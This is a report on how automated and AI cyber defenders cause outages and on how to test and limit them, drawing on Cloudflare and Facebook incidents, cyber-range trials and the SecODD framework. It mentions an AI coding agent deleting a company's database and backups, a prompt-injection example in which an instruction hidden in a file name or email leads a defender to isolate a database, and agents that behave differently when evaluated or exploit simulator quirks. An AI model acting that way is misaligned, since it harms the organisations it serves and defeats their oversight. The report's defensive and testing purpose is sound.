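On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions added duplicate entries to the file of traits that Cloudflare's software uses to detect bots. The file normally held about 60 traits, but the duplicates pushed it past the software's limit of 200. According to Cloudflare's report on the outage (2025), the newer version of its traffic software then stopped with an error, and visitors to customers' websites got an error page. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who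 used the scores to block bots also blocked large numbers of real visitors.

Failures began at about 11:20, core traffic recovered by 14:30, and all services were back at 17:06. Cloudflare later said the outage lasted about two hours and ten minutes, which does not match these times. Much of the delay came from misdiagnosis. At first only part of the database produced bad files, so the network repeatedly failed and recovered, which led staff to suspect an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate systems, happened to fail too, and this strengthened their suspicion.

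Less than three weeks later, on 5 December, Cloudflare was updating its filters to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. It released the main change gradually. An internal testing tool could not handle the change, so engineers turned the tool off with a kill switch that takes effect across the whole network within seconds. Cloudflare had used the switch many times, but never on this kind of rule (Cloudflare, 2025). Using it this time exposed a programming error that had been there for years, and websites accounting for about 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for 25 minutes. After the November outage, the company had planned changes that it believes would have limited the damage, but it had not finished them.

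Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) describes the completed programme. Cloudflare now releases most internal configuration changes in steps and automatically reverses them if errors increase. If the software receives a file it can't read, it keeps using the last good one.

### When staff lose their repair tools

| Incident | What staff or customers could not use | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| McAfee, 2010 | The network connection to affected machines | A few hours to a few days |
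| Facebook, 2021 | Remote access, and tools that needed the name servers | Almost 6 hours |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | The crashed machines, including their means of receiving updates | About 99 per cent back after 10 days |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Some repair tools, and the customer login page | About 3 hours for core traffic, nearly 6 for everything |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Some repair tools | 25 minutes |

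The incidents differ too much in size and cause for the table to show how much time each obstacle added. In December, for example, engineers knew what they had just changed, and the same system that had spread the change reversed it across the network in about a minute. In November, they spent about two hours looking for the cause.

Facebook's report gives the clearest account of a blocked repair. Its normal remote access and its separate emergency network both failed. Engineers had to travel to the data centres, where physical security slowed their entry and the equipment was designed to be hard to modify even with physical access. Facebook considered the slower recovery an acceptable tradeoff for better security on ordinary days. That is reasonable for physical security, but it doesn't justify repair tools that stop working when the name servers do.

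During both outages, Cloudflare's own security systems kept some staff from the tools they needed. In November, customers who were not already logged in could not reach their settings, because the login page used a Cloudflare product that had failed. The company has since created backup access for 18 important internal services, and more than 200 employees practised using it in April 2026. Previously, only a handful of people had emergency access, and it covered few tools.

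Restoring a service can cause a second failure. Facebook brought its systems back gradually because a sudden return of traffic could have caused more crashes, and power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts. At Cloudflare, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the customer dashboard after engineers replaced the bad file.

### How these failures differ from a relay's

The safeguards in these incidents made decisions like those of relays, but they were built into the systems they protected. A relay is separate from the conductors it protects, so the line stays intact even if the relay breaks. CrowdStrike's software ran inside the operating system, so its own error stopped the computer. Every affected request had to pass through Cloudflare's bot filter.

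An operator can often undo a false trip by closing a breaker, but McAfee's program had removed a file that the computer needed to work, and someone had to put it back. Substations have batteries that can operate relays and breakers when the surrounding lines are dead, but Facebook's tools for repairing its network depended on that same network. Grids can have this problem too, as when the Chilean company lost its remote-control system in 2025.

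Software also spreads an error faster. A utility normally changes relay settings one line or one substation at a time, whereas CrowdStrike's rule reached millions of computers before the company could withdraw it. The closest grid parallel is the data centres with copied settings, but the companies had installed that equipment over several years.

### No public case of an AI defender yet

None of these outages began with an AI defender disconnecting something. McAfee's program compared files with a fixed description, and Facebook's servers applied a simple rule. CrowdStrike states that the faulty rules were separate from its AI detection. Cloudflare's bad file belonged to a machine-learning model, but the failure came from the software around the model.

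As of early December 2026, there appears to be no well-documented public case of an AI defender wrongly disconnecting a service. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a company that mistakenly isolates its own server has little reason to say so, and outsiders may see only an unexplained outage.

The nearest case in 2026 involved Railway, which runs software for other companies, partly on Google's cloud. On 19 May, Google's systems suspended Railway's main account there in an automated action that affected many customers. Google had not publicly explained the suspension when InfoQ (2026) covered it, so it is unclear whether AI played any part or what the action was meant to prevent.

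Service can stay down for hours even when such a decision is reversed quickly, as the timeline by Khanduri and De Arkland, of Railway, shows. Google restored access at 22:29, seven minutes after Railway asked for urgent help, but Railway's machines there remained stopped and its disks inaccessible. Full service returned only at 07:58 the next morning, according to webhosting.today (2026). The custom

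programs that Railway ran on Amazon's cloud and on its own hardware kept running throughout, but customers could not reach them because the route depended on Google. A defender that freezes an account could cause the same kind of delay even if an analyst unfreezes it within minutes.

AI agents in roles other than defense have already caused serious outages. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a coding agent that misinterpreted a routine task at PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, and deleted the company's main database and all the backups. The outage lasted 30 hours. The case is relevant to AI defenders because the agent's permissions covered both the service and the means of restoring it.

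### Release updates in stages

A maker should send each update to a small group of customers first and check for problems before sending it to more. This should apply to rules, settings and model versions as well as program code. Cloudflare already released its code in stages in 2025, but both outages came from configuration changes, which bypassed those stages.

Staging works well against an error that affects everyone. If an update crashes every defender and the maker first sends it to 50 of its 5,000 customers, 50 organisations have an outage instead of 5,000. Staging works less well against a rare error. If the update causes wrongful isolations only at the 10 customers that use a certain migration tool, a random first group of 50 has about a 10 per cent chance of including any of them, and a group of 500 has about a 65 per cent chance. The first group should therefore contain as many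 different kinds of system as possible, and the maker should wait long enough for weekly and monthly jobs to run before sending the update to the rest.

Customers in the last group go without protection against the newest attacks while they wait. After the 2010 outage, McAfee recommended, among other things, that customers delay each update so that others would run into any errors first. Jason, who lists the recommendations, asks what happens if everybody delays. Nobody would then find the errors early, so the maker should assign the groups. For an urgent threat, the maker could shorten the stages and send everyone the new detection with permission only to raise alerts, while extending the power to isolate more slowly. Some staging is still necessary, because a file like CrowdStrike's would crash even a defender that can only raise alerts.

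A third Cloudflare outage shows that staging helps even when it is accidental. On 20 February 2026, an automated clean-up task began removing customers' internet routes. Cloudflare had written the task as part of its safety programme, to replace risky manual work. Tuber and Trumic (2026) report in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that the task removed about 1,100 of 4,306 sets of addresses before an engineer stopped it 50 minutes later. Three-quarters of the routes remained in place because the task worked through the list gradually. Cloudflare now plans an automatic stop for removals that are too fast or too broad.

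### Decide what happens when the defender's input is malformed

The clean-up task went wrong because it requested the routes awaiting deletion but left the value in that request empty, so the receiving system returned every route. A defender could make a similar error if it requested the machines linked to a suspicious account without giving the account name. Any request that can lead to a disruptive action should fail when a required value is blank.

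When rules or settings are malformed, the defender should keep using the last version that worked, as Cloudflare's software now does, and alert staff that this version is out of date. If no earlier version is available, the organisation has to choose between letting activity continue and blocking it. Cloudflare makes this choice separately for each function. A bot filter can usually let visitors through unscored, because most are harmless. A login system should refuse access, because letting everyone in would also let in attackers.

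An AI defender that has lost an essential input should stop isolating machines on its own, but continue to record events and raise alerts. An attacker could exploit this by corrupting the input. Staff should therefore treat the loss as a possible attack and decide which machines to isolate themselves until they have restored the input or found another source.

### Keep a repair path that the defender cannot block

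Staff need a way to reverse the defender's actions that uses a separate network connection, separate accounts and a separate login system. The defender should have no permission to change any of these. Facebook's emergency network failed along with its ordinary one, so the organisation should test whether its emergency path is independent. To do this, it should isolate a server with the defender's strictest settings and then reconnect it using only that path.

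The test should cover the defender's off switch for every kind of action the defender can take, because Cloudflare's kill switch failed on the one kind of rule it had never been used on. It should also confirm that staff can restore the earlier settings. In February 2026 many Cloudflare customers could restore their own routes from the dashboard, but about 300 sets of addresses had also lost the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's services. Engineers had to restore those settings by hand, and finished more than four hours after they had stopped the task. A defender should therefore save a copy of a machine's configuration that it cannot delete before making changes.

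An emergency path is also attractive to attackers because the defender can't intervene there. The organisation should keep the credentials offline, require two people to use them, and have every use trigger an alert to staff outside the defender's control. The defender may report suspicious activity on the path, but only a person should be able to close it.

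## Testing AI defenders for wrong and harmful actions

There is no well-documented public case of an AI defender taking down a live service, so evidence about such mistakes has to come from trials. Most trials measure how well a defender stops attacks, but few measure how much service it interrupts. In one trial that did, losses were higher with either of two automated defenders running than with the attacker left unopposed, under every condition tested.

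### From a log entry to a disconnected machine

That trial took place in a cyber range, an isolated network built for practising attack and defence. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, used 37 virtual machines in a range run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency. Their defenders worked in four steps:

1. Software on each machine records events such as logins, and sends those that match a detection rule to a central server.
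2. Every 30 seconds, another program collects the new events and translates them into simple facts, such as an attempt to change data on the file server.
3. The defender reads these facts and either waits or picks one action on one machine.
4. The server sends the command, which shuts the machine down or blocks its traffic to other parts of the network.

Defenders differ mainly in the third step. A playbook is a fixed list of responses, such as isolating the application server whenever a program renames more than 3,000 files a minute. An agent trained by reinforcement learning has practised in a simulator that graded it with a numerical score called the reward, and it isolates the server if doing so raised its score in similar situations. An agent built on a language model can search the logs, check the change schedule and explain its conclusion in words, but it can misread what it finds.

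A language model's output is text, so it needs an extra check before the fourth step. In *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026), the model can query the logs but cannot send commands. It has to finish with a structured report that names an action and a target. Ordinary software then rejects the report if it is malformed or requests an action that isn't on an approved list. This check blocks unapproved types of action, but it would still accept a well-formed request to block the wrong server.

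Product descriptions reveal little about which of these steps need a person. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) lists Microsoft Security Copilot, Exabeam Copilot and Cymulate AI Copilot as systems that support phishing triage, threat analysis and incident response. A product can support incident response by drafting a report for an analyst or by disabling an account itself. Autonomy levels don't show which steps need a person either. The survey's scale runs from 0, for fixed answers, to 4, for continuous planning and learning, but it rates how far a system directs itself. A playbook would rate low on that scale and might still have permission to isolate every server in the company. A buyer has to check the documentation for each disruptive action, and then the settings on its own network.

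### Worse than doing nothing

Nyberg's team attacked the 37 machines with an automated tool for two hours at a time. The tool either explored the network broadly or took the fastest route to the payroll server. In some runs, simulated staff exchanged emails, opened files and logged in to other machines. The team ran 134 such episodes with four automated policies: doing nothing, a fixed rule that acted on every alert, and two agents trained by reinforcement learning, one of which had practised with false and missing alerts. Five people with experience reading logs also tried the task, with the same two actions available.

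Each machine had ratings from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. At every time step, a machine under the attacker's control cost the sum of its first two ratings. A machine that the defender had shut down cost its availability rating, and one that it had blocked cost half of that. These are the average costs with simulated staff present:

| Defender | Broad attack: damage | Lost service | Total | Direct attack: damage | Lost service | Total |
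|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 |
| Fixed rule | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 |
| Trained agent | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 |
| Agent trained with false alerts | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 |
| People | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 |

Every automated defender reduced the damage from the attack. But against the direct attack, the first trained agent caused 11,770 points of lost service while preventing 1,448 points of damage, or about eight points lost for each point prevented. It would still rank first among the automated defenders if they were compared only on damage from the attack.

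The people did far better because they ignored most false alerts. But only two of them faced the broad attack, and only three faced the direct one. Against the direct attack, their average result was slightly worse than doing nothing.

Ordinary staff activity increased both false alerts and lost service. To measure false alerts, Nyberg and colleagues ran the network without an attacker, so every sign of attack was false. At each time step, the chance of a false sign of a given type of attack on a given machine was 1.7 per cent without staff activity and 3.3 per cent with it. For the agent trained with false alerts, adding staff raised the measured loss of service during the direct attack from 1,541 to 4,157. For that agent to be worth running, attack damage would have had to count about 1.25 times as heavily without staff and 3.4 times as heavily with them.

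These penalties are assigned values, so they don't measure what users experienced. The score also penalizes every disconnected machine, whether or not the attacker had reached it, so it doesn't show how much of the penalty came from false trips. The penalty starts when the defender sends a command, even though some commands never ran because a queue was full.

### Side effects on working machines

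The first version of the blocking command cut a machine off from the rest of the network, including the server that collected its logs, so the defender could no longer see what happened on that machine. Another planned action removed compromised user accounts. The attack tool usually took over the main administrator account, and removing that account broke the machine, so the team dropped the action. The simulated staff also caused a problem by turning machines back on after the defender had shut them down. The team disabled this behaviour, though real staff might well do the same.

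For several rounds the attack tool was faulty, and the team credited the defenders with stopping its attacks. The team noticed the fault only when it compared the results with runs in which nobody defended the network. From then on, it checked every day that an attack succeeded when the network was undefended.

The simulator in which the agents trained, described in *The MAL Simulator* (Nyberg et al., 2026), could not have revealed these problems. Its episodes were longer than those in the range, so the rankings can be compared but the scores can't. In the simulator, with 1 per cent false and missed alerts, the agent trained with false alerts came first, then the fixed rule, then the other agent. These three finished in the same order in the range. But doing nothing came last in the simulator by a wide margin, while in the range with staff present it came second against the broad attack and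 first against the direct one. A buyer who had only the simulator's results would have chosen the right agent but wrongly concluded that any of the three was much better than doing nothing.

False alerts probably explain part of the gap. They were rarer in the simulator than in the range and fell evenly on all machines, whereas in the range they clustered on the machines that staff used. Even a false-alert rate of 1 per cent raised the fixed rule's simulated cost from 6,147 to 61,653. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) warn of another possible cause in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, which draws on a workshop of 25 specialists. An agent may learn to exploit quirks of the simulator, then behave unpredictably on a real network.

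### What other trials count as a false positive

*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) reports a much lower error rate. Its system first learns from past logs which events tend to cause which others, then turns the result into a map of permitted steps. The defender cannot take a disruptive action until it has gathered the evidence the map requires. One agent then argues for a response, a more cautious one looks for harmless explanations, and the case goes to a person if they strongly disagree.

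On recorded traffic from a laboratory network of internet-connected devices, the system misclassified 1.8 per cent of harmless cases as attacks, compared with 8.4 to 11.2 per cent for three existing detectors. Removing the causal map raised the rate to 59.4 per cent, and removing the cautious agent raised it to 21.2 per cent, so both parts mattered on this data. The system also caught 96.1 per cent of the attacks, so its low false-alarm rate didn't come from flagging too little.

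But the system disconnected nothing, so the test could not measure the harm a false positive would cause. Zhang and colleagues also report that 99.7 per cent of its alarms were real. Combined with the other error rates, that figure implies roughly 85 per cent of the test cases were attacks. In the earlier example of a million events with 100 attacks, the system would raise 96 real alarms and about 18,000 false ones.

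*COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents that reconfigured firewalls, routers and computers on an emulated company network after an attack. Across 1,782 attempts, the researchers replayed the attack and checked whether the compromised machine could still reach another local machine and a website. A single agent hindered the attack and kept both connections working in 10.7 per cent of attempts. A team of agents that reviewed one another's work did so in 46.7 per cent, but it broke a connection in 12 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the single agent. As with a more sensitive relay, stronger action against the attack came with more interruptions. The tests checked only two connections from the compromised machine, so they would have missed a change that stopped payroll for everyone else.

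Barbieri and colleagues ran 18 trials, each with an attack in progress. Their agents contained the attack in 13 trials, wrote an unusable report in four and decided not to act in one. In all 13 successful trials, the agents blocked the attacker's own connection. In one run, the same outside address also carried legitimate monitoring traffic on a different port, and the agent blocked only the malicious port. That is a good sign, but a false-positive rate can't be calculated from these trials because all of them included an attack.

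| Trial | What counted as a false positive | Was its cost measured? | Were legitimate users present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyberg and colleagues | A sign of attack when no attacker was running | Partly: assigned costs covered all disconnections, right or wrong | Simulated staff, in some runs |
| Zhang and colleagues | A harmless case classed as an attack | No | No, only recorded traffic |
| Frydman and colleagues | No rate; a change failed if it broke either connection test | No, only pass or fail | No |
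| Barbieri and colleagues | Nothing, as every run contained an attack | No | No attack-free runs |

### How a reward sets the threshold

An agent trained by reinforcement learning learns how harmful an outage is only through its reward. *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) lists the penalties in CAGE 2, a popular simulator for training defenders. Each turn, the agent loses 0.1 points for a breached user machine, 1 for a breached server and 10 if the attacker disrupts the main operational server. It also loses 1 point for restoring a machine, which interrupts that machine's service.

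Suppose 50 turns remain, and restoring a server would keep the attacker out for all of them. If p is the probability that the server is breached, restoring it saves 50 × p points on average and costs 1. It therefore pays whenever

p > 1 / 50 = 2%

If the outage really did as much harm as 20 turns of a breached server, the threshold should be 20 / 50, or 40 per cent. The agent doesn't calculate p, but it learns by trial and error to act as if it did. A reward that undercounts downtime by a factor of 20 therefore trains an agent to interrupt servers on far weaker evidence than the organisation would accept. The agent's training score wouldn't show the problem, because it contains the same undercount.

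The Swedish trial penalised downtime at every step. The defender lost 7 points a step for a workstation the attacker controlled, 5 for one the defender had shut down and 2.5 for one it had blocked. Leaving aside the risk to other machines, shutting down a workstation improves the score only if the chance that the attacker would otherwise take it is above 5/7, or 71 per cent. For blocking, the threshold is 36 per cent. But the domain controller, which handles logins for many machines, had the same penalties as a single workstation, so they left out the services that would fail along with it.

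The undercount is worse when the simulator has no ordinary users. Hicks and colleagues warn that an agent trained in such a simulator may learn to defend well while severely disrupting normal traffic. *Ask the Expert* (2026) describes a further problem with combining everything into one total, which is that the hidden penalties lead crude agents either to hesitate during an attack or to disrupt critical services blindly. The reward in *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (2026) has a separate term for unnecessary disruption, such as isolating a machine that the attacker never reached. This makes the assumption visible, but somebody still has to choose the term's weight.

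In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained some agents with a reward that they earned only while the attacker was contained, and with no penalty for restoring machines. In a version of CAGE 2, these agents nonetheless restored machines less often than agents trained on the standard penalties, possibly because an agent that confines the attacker early has less to restore. They also let the attacker disrupt the operational server 0.28 times per run, compared with 0.03 for the standard agents, but kept the attacker from gaining high-level access to most other important machines. The study's main score counts compromised machines and ignores downtime. A buyer therefore can't infer from an agent's reward how often it will interrupt service, and needs a direct count of interruptions.

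### How fast a defender has to be

The argument for letting a defender act alone is that people may respond too late. In Barbieri's trials, the agent blocked the attacker 26 to 76 seconds after receiving its first instructions. When one model failed to produce a usable report, the attack spread to seven machines and stole four files, in runs that lasted less than four minutes on average. An analyst who took five minutes to read the alert would have been too late. However, the attack was scripted, the network was small, and the 26 to 76 seconds exclude the time it took to raise the alert.

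Simulations also suggest that the attacker's timing matters. In one set of simulations by Bates and colleagues, the best defending agents held the attacker to an average of 0.9 machines when the two sides took strict turns and the attacker went first. The average rose to 4.5 when the attacker could sometimes move twice in a row. In Nyberg's simulator, every defender did worse against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which moved faster than the scripted attackers and favoured a route that left fewer traces.

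Attackers can use AI agents too. Lazer and colleagues warn that such agents find and exploit weaknesses faster. Frydman and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models attacked simulated networks at least as well as agents trained specifically for the task.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests how well AI models can attack simulated networks. A test without active defenders can show that an attack succeeds, but not how soon a defender would have noticed it or how quickly the defender would have needed to respond.

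Speed also helps less when the defender acts on the wrong machine. The Swedish attack tool needed about two hours to reach its goals, and human defenders had the lowest total cost against the broad attack. The automated defenders could take only one action every 30 seconds. Attack damage rose for two of the three automated defenders when simulated staff were present, and Nyberg and colleagues suggest that handling false alerts may have given the attacker more time. Acting without approval is therefore easiest to justify when an attack is fast and leaves clear evidence, and a vendor should show that both conditions hold for each action it wants to automate.

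### The minimum test report

A buyer should ask for at least the following:

1. The result with no defender, on the same network and against the same attack, with proof that the attack succeeds when nobody opposes it.
2. Runs with ordinary users and no attacker, including work that resembles an attack, such as a bulk migration. Every disruptive action in these runs is a false trip.
3. For runs with an attack, the number of attacks missed, and the number of actions against machines the attacker had not reached.
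4. The minutes of service lost and the number of people affected, measured from the users' side and including services that depend on the disconnected machine.
5. The time from the attacker's first hostile act to a disconnection that worked. A clock that starts at the alert or at the model's first instructions leaves out the delay in detection.
6. The average of the worst 5 per cent of runs as well as the overall average, and the spread between separately trained versions of the same agent.
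7. Any total score broken into its parts, then recalculated with downtime counted at half and at twice its original weight.
8. Every command that failed or had a side effect, and every run left out of the results. Barbieri's team planned 36 runs and analysed 18, and explained that the companies hosting three of the six models had rejected their requests.
9. The version of the model, its settings, its permissions, and whether the machines were real, emulated or simulated.

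The report should also give the total time that machines spent under the defender's control, because a short trial can't establish a low error rate. Western power lines and other equipment at 100 to 199 kilovolts had about three misoperations a year per hundred elements. To be 95 per cent confident that a defender's rate of false trips is lower than that, a tester would need about 100 machine-years with no false trips. The Swedish trial's 134 episodes total about 1.1 machine-years. A company with 1,200 machines could collect 100 machine-years in a month of shadow operation, though the result would cover only the kinds of work its staff did that month.

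## Deciding which disruptive actions an AI defender may take alone

A good test report tells a buyer how often a defender disconnects the wrong machine, but someone in the organisation must still decide which actions the defender may take without asking. Protection engineers decided this for relays long ago and nearly always let them act alone. A defender's task differs enough from a relay's that the same answer would be reckless for some actions and needlessly crude for others.

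### Where the comparison with relays breaks down

Engineers can calculate beforehand what a relay will measure during a fault. Afterwards, they can usually tell from recordings or a scorched insulator whether the relay was right to trip.

An AI defender may never find out whether its action was correct. If it isolates the application server in the first minute of an attack, before the attacker encrypts anything, the only evidence left may be a few odd logins that an employee could also have produced. The reviewer then has to record the case as "unknown". With many unknowns, an organisation can't calculate a reliable rate of wrongful isolations.

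A defender built on a language model is also harder to test than a relay. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cybersecurity agencies from five countries warn that AI agents may respond differently to prompts that appear identical, and may behave differently when someone is evaluating them.

The largest difference is that an attacker can provoke a false trip. Suppose someone has stolen an ordinary employee's password for the application server. That account has no power to shut the server down, but it can rename 4,000 of the employee's own files in a minute. If the defender isolates the server for anything above 3,000, the attacker has caused an outage with the defender's powers. Security specialists call a trusted program that someone misuses in this way a confused deputy. Other versions are just as cheap:

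- entering wrong passwords for every name in the staff directory, so that the defender locks everyone out;
- sending hostile traffic with a forged return address, so that the defender blocks a payment company;
- hiding an instruction in a file name or an email, such as a fake note from an administrator, so that a language model follows it and isolates the database.

A more accurate detector does not solve this problem, because the alarm correctly signals an attack. The cost-based threshold then applies to the probability that isolating the server would reduce the harm, which may be close to zero. A narrower action is a better remedy. If the defender suspends the account that is renaming the files, the attacker can no longer use the stolen password and customers keep the service.

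In other respects a defender can do better than a relay. It can read the change schedule, open the renamed files and message the engineer who runs migrations. It can also choose among many responses, whereas most relays can only trip or wait, but this makes it harder to test. Lazer and colleagues describe a proposal to divide the work among several agents, each responsible for one stage of defence, which would leave each agent with fewer actions to choose from.

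Experience with power grids is most useful for deciding how much an AI defender may disconnect alone, because isolating a server shifts its load and breaks the services that depend on it, even when there is good evidence for isolating it. That experience is much less useful for predicting how often a defender will be wrong, which can only be measured in trials on real networks.

### How much should people approve?

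The case for full autonomy is that approval takes too long. *Autonomous AI Defense* (Aubley, 2026) argues that defenders can match attackers' speed only if AI detects and repairs without waiting for a person at every step. Aubley runs Sevii, a company that sells such systems, but governments make similar arguments. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026), by an Estonian group that includes senior officials, holds that "human-paced defence is no longer enough". It reports that the time between a software flaw becoming public and someone exploiting it has shrunk from months to days, and sometimes to hours. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is planning a national system of defensive agents called Cyber Shield, says that attackers with AI can cut reconnaissance and the search for flaws from weeks to minutes (The Record, *Britain plans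 to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*).

The number of alerts is also a reason to let an AI defender take some actions alone. Suppose a company's tools raise 2,000 alerts a day and an analyst needs five minutes for each. Reading them all would take about 167 hours, a day's work for 21 people. Analysts who have to approve hundreds of requests will probably start approving them by reflex, and their approval will no longer be a safeguard.

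But most of the evidence about speed concerns finding and exploiting flaws, and the main answer is faster patching. It doesn't show that ten minutes is too long to wait before isolating a server. That depends on how fast an attack moves inside the network. Aubley also writes that attackers get a 241-day head start on average, but approvals that take minutes can't explain much of that delay. If only ten of the 2,000 daily alerts lead to a request to isolate an important server, an analyst can review those ten in 50 minutes.

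Aubley recommends that the AI act alone on low-risk systems but get staff approval before isolating, restarting or patching high-value ones. Under this approach, called graded autonomy, the AI's authority depends on the asset and the action. It lets people spend their time on the few decisions that could cause serious harm, but someone has to keep the grades up to date, because a server that was unimportant in January may be running payroll by June. Attackers will also prefer to work on the systems where the defender has to wait for approval.

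A stricter position requires a person to authorise anything irreversible, because nobody can correct a mistake in a later review and someone has to answer for the result. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that "all defensive problems are political problems". Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, applies this to ordinary companies, where a firewall change may wait because nobody is certain what it would break. An AI product can make the change faster, but managers still take the blame if the shop floor stops.

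Waiting for a person to decide can also do irreversible harm, since nobody can recall stolen data and a company without good backups may never recover encrypted files. But the defender can usually take a reversible action while it waits. It can isolate a machine instead of wiping it, or suspend an account instead of deleting it, and leave the permanent step to a person. The rule on irreversible actions therefore sacrifices little protection, and it fits easily into graded autonomy as the top grade. The hard cases are reversible actions that do great damage while they last, such as isolating the only server that runs a service.

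### Load shedding: agreed in advance and limited in size

Power grids already let machines cut off customers who have no electrical fault. Underfrequency load shedding, which operated in both Chile and Spain, disconnects some customers to keep power on for the rest. Planners decide beforehand which customers will lose power and at what grid frequency.

Suppose a 50-hertz grid with 10,000 megawatts of demand suddenly loses 1,500 megawatts of generation. Its planners have set up four stages of 500 megawatts each:

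| Frequency | Total demand disconnected | Shortage left |
|---|---|---|
| 49.0 Hz | 500 MW | 1,000 MW |
| 48.8 Hz | 1,000 MW | 500 MW |
| 48.6 Hz | 1,500 MW | None |
| 48.4 Hz | Grid does not reach this stage | |

Each relay in the scheme responds only to the frequency at its own substation. None measures the size of the shortage, so the scheme relies on staging to disconnect the right amount of load. If the stages are too close together or the breakers are slow, a later stage may operate before an earlier one has taken effect. The scheme then disconnects too much load, and the frequency can rise far enough to trip generators.

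Load shedding also fails when the problem is not the one its planners expected, as in Spain, where the problem was high voltage.

An organisation could agree on similar stages for responding to a spreading attack. The defender might first disconnect test machines, then internal reporting, then the staff file store, but never the payment system. After each stage it would check whether the attack was still spreading. The service owners would have accepted the order beforehand, so nobody would need to negotiate during the attack. The Spanish problem could still recur. If the attacker is using a stolen administrator password, disconnecting test machines may achieve nothing, and each further stage takes more services offline. A sensible rule would require the defender to stop and call a person after two stages with no effect.

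### Reclosing: undo the disconnection and test it

Most faults on overhead lines are temporary. Lightning creates a conducting path through the air, and the path disappears once the breakers cut off the current. Automatic reclosing takes advantage of this by closing the breakers again after a set time, often less than a second. If the fault has gone, the line is back in service. If it hasn't, the relay trips the line again, and after a set number of attempts the breakers stay open until a person intervenes.

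Reclosing limits the harm from many trips, but each attempt on a permanent fault sends another surge of current through the equipment and causes another voltage dip, like those that made American data centres switch to backup power in 2024. Reclosing can also put current back into a fallen conductor that is touching a person or dry grass, so some utilities switch it off during the fire season. The rest of the grid may also change during the wait, as it did in Chile.

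A defender can copy the method by isolating a server briefly, examining it, and then restoring its connections one at a time, starting with those customers need. If the suspicious activity returned, the defender would isolate the server again and should then leave the decision to a person.

Timed reconnection is riskier for computers than for power grids. Malicious software is still there after an hour of isolation, and its author can program it to stay inactive until the server is back online. A quiet reconnection is therefore weak evidence that a server is clean. Timed reconnection suits mild actions, such as blocking an outside address. An isolated server should be reviewed when the timer runs out, before it regains full access.

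### SecODD: authority tied to declared conditions

Load shedding and reclosing are safe only in conditions that planners have thought about. The SecODD framework of October 2026 applies the same idea to AI defenders. Kang and colleagues borrow it from self-driving cars. A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may drive itself, such as motorways in daylight. A defender's domain has four dimensions: the asset, the time, the sensitivity of the data, and the action. The organisation lists the combinations it permits:

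permitted domain ⊆ assets × times × data × actions

Five kinds of asset, three kinds of period, three levels of data and seven actions make 315 combinations, and the defender may act alone only in those on the list. In Kang and colleagues' example, the defender may isolate a machine outside live service during normal supervised hours. Two people must approve isolating a customer-facing service. During a migration, or when information about planned changes is missing or out of date, the defender may only advise.

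An exception may temporarily let the defender isolate a live system when there are strong signs of ransomware and recent proof that the defender's own software is intact. This is sensible, but an attacker who can fake signs of ransomware could use the exception to widen the defender's powers.

The defender is always in one of four control states:

| State | What the defender may do |
|---|---|
| Advisory | Propose an action, which a person approves or rejects |
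| Reversible | Act alone if staff can undo the action within a set time |
| High-impact | Take serious actions that someone authorised in advance, with a compulsory review afterwards |
| Halt | Nothing beyond a safe minimum |

Kang and colleagues also quantify human oversight with the intervention probability P, the chance that a qualified person could override the defender within the time allowed. If staff managed this in 45 of 50 daytime drills but only 20 of 50 at night, P is 0.9 by day and 0.4 at night. A company that describes this defender as "supervised" would have to explain why P is so low at night.

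After an incident, the framework gives the organisation that deployed the defender a score:

L = α × (1 if the action was outside the domain) + β × (1 − P) + γ × (1 if a required safeguard failed)

The required safeguards include independent testing, logs that the defender can't rewrite, and regular practice at overriding and reversing its actions. A wrongful isolation outside the domain scores 1.1 if the safeguards worked, all three weights are 1, and P is 0.9. The score measures responsibility rather than damages. But nobody has calibrated the weights, and the three answers are more informative separately than added together.

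Kang and colleagues applied the framework to two invented incidents. In the first, the defender isolated the application server during a migration. Staff could reverse the isolation and the evidence was complete, but the action fell outside the domain because the defender had no record of the migration. Kang and colleagues would require two independent signs of ransomware in future, and would suspend the defender's authority if it kept making this mistake on the same kind of asset.

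The second concerns login codes that change with the time of day. After maintenance, a server's clock drifts, so genuine employees' codes stop working. The defender interprets the burst of failed logins as an attack and revokes accounts across the whole organisation. It has no signal that maintenance is under way and no limit on how many accounts it can revoke. Kang and colleagues would remove this power from the defender and require approval from both a security supervisor and the person responsible for accounts. In the meantime, the defender could slow down login attempts, ask for extra proof of identity or block the source of the failures.

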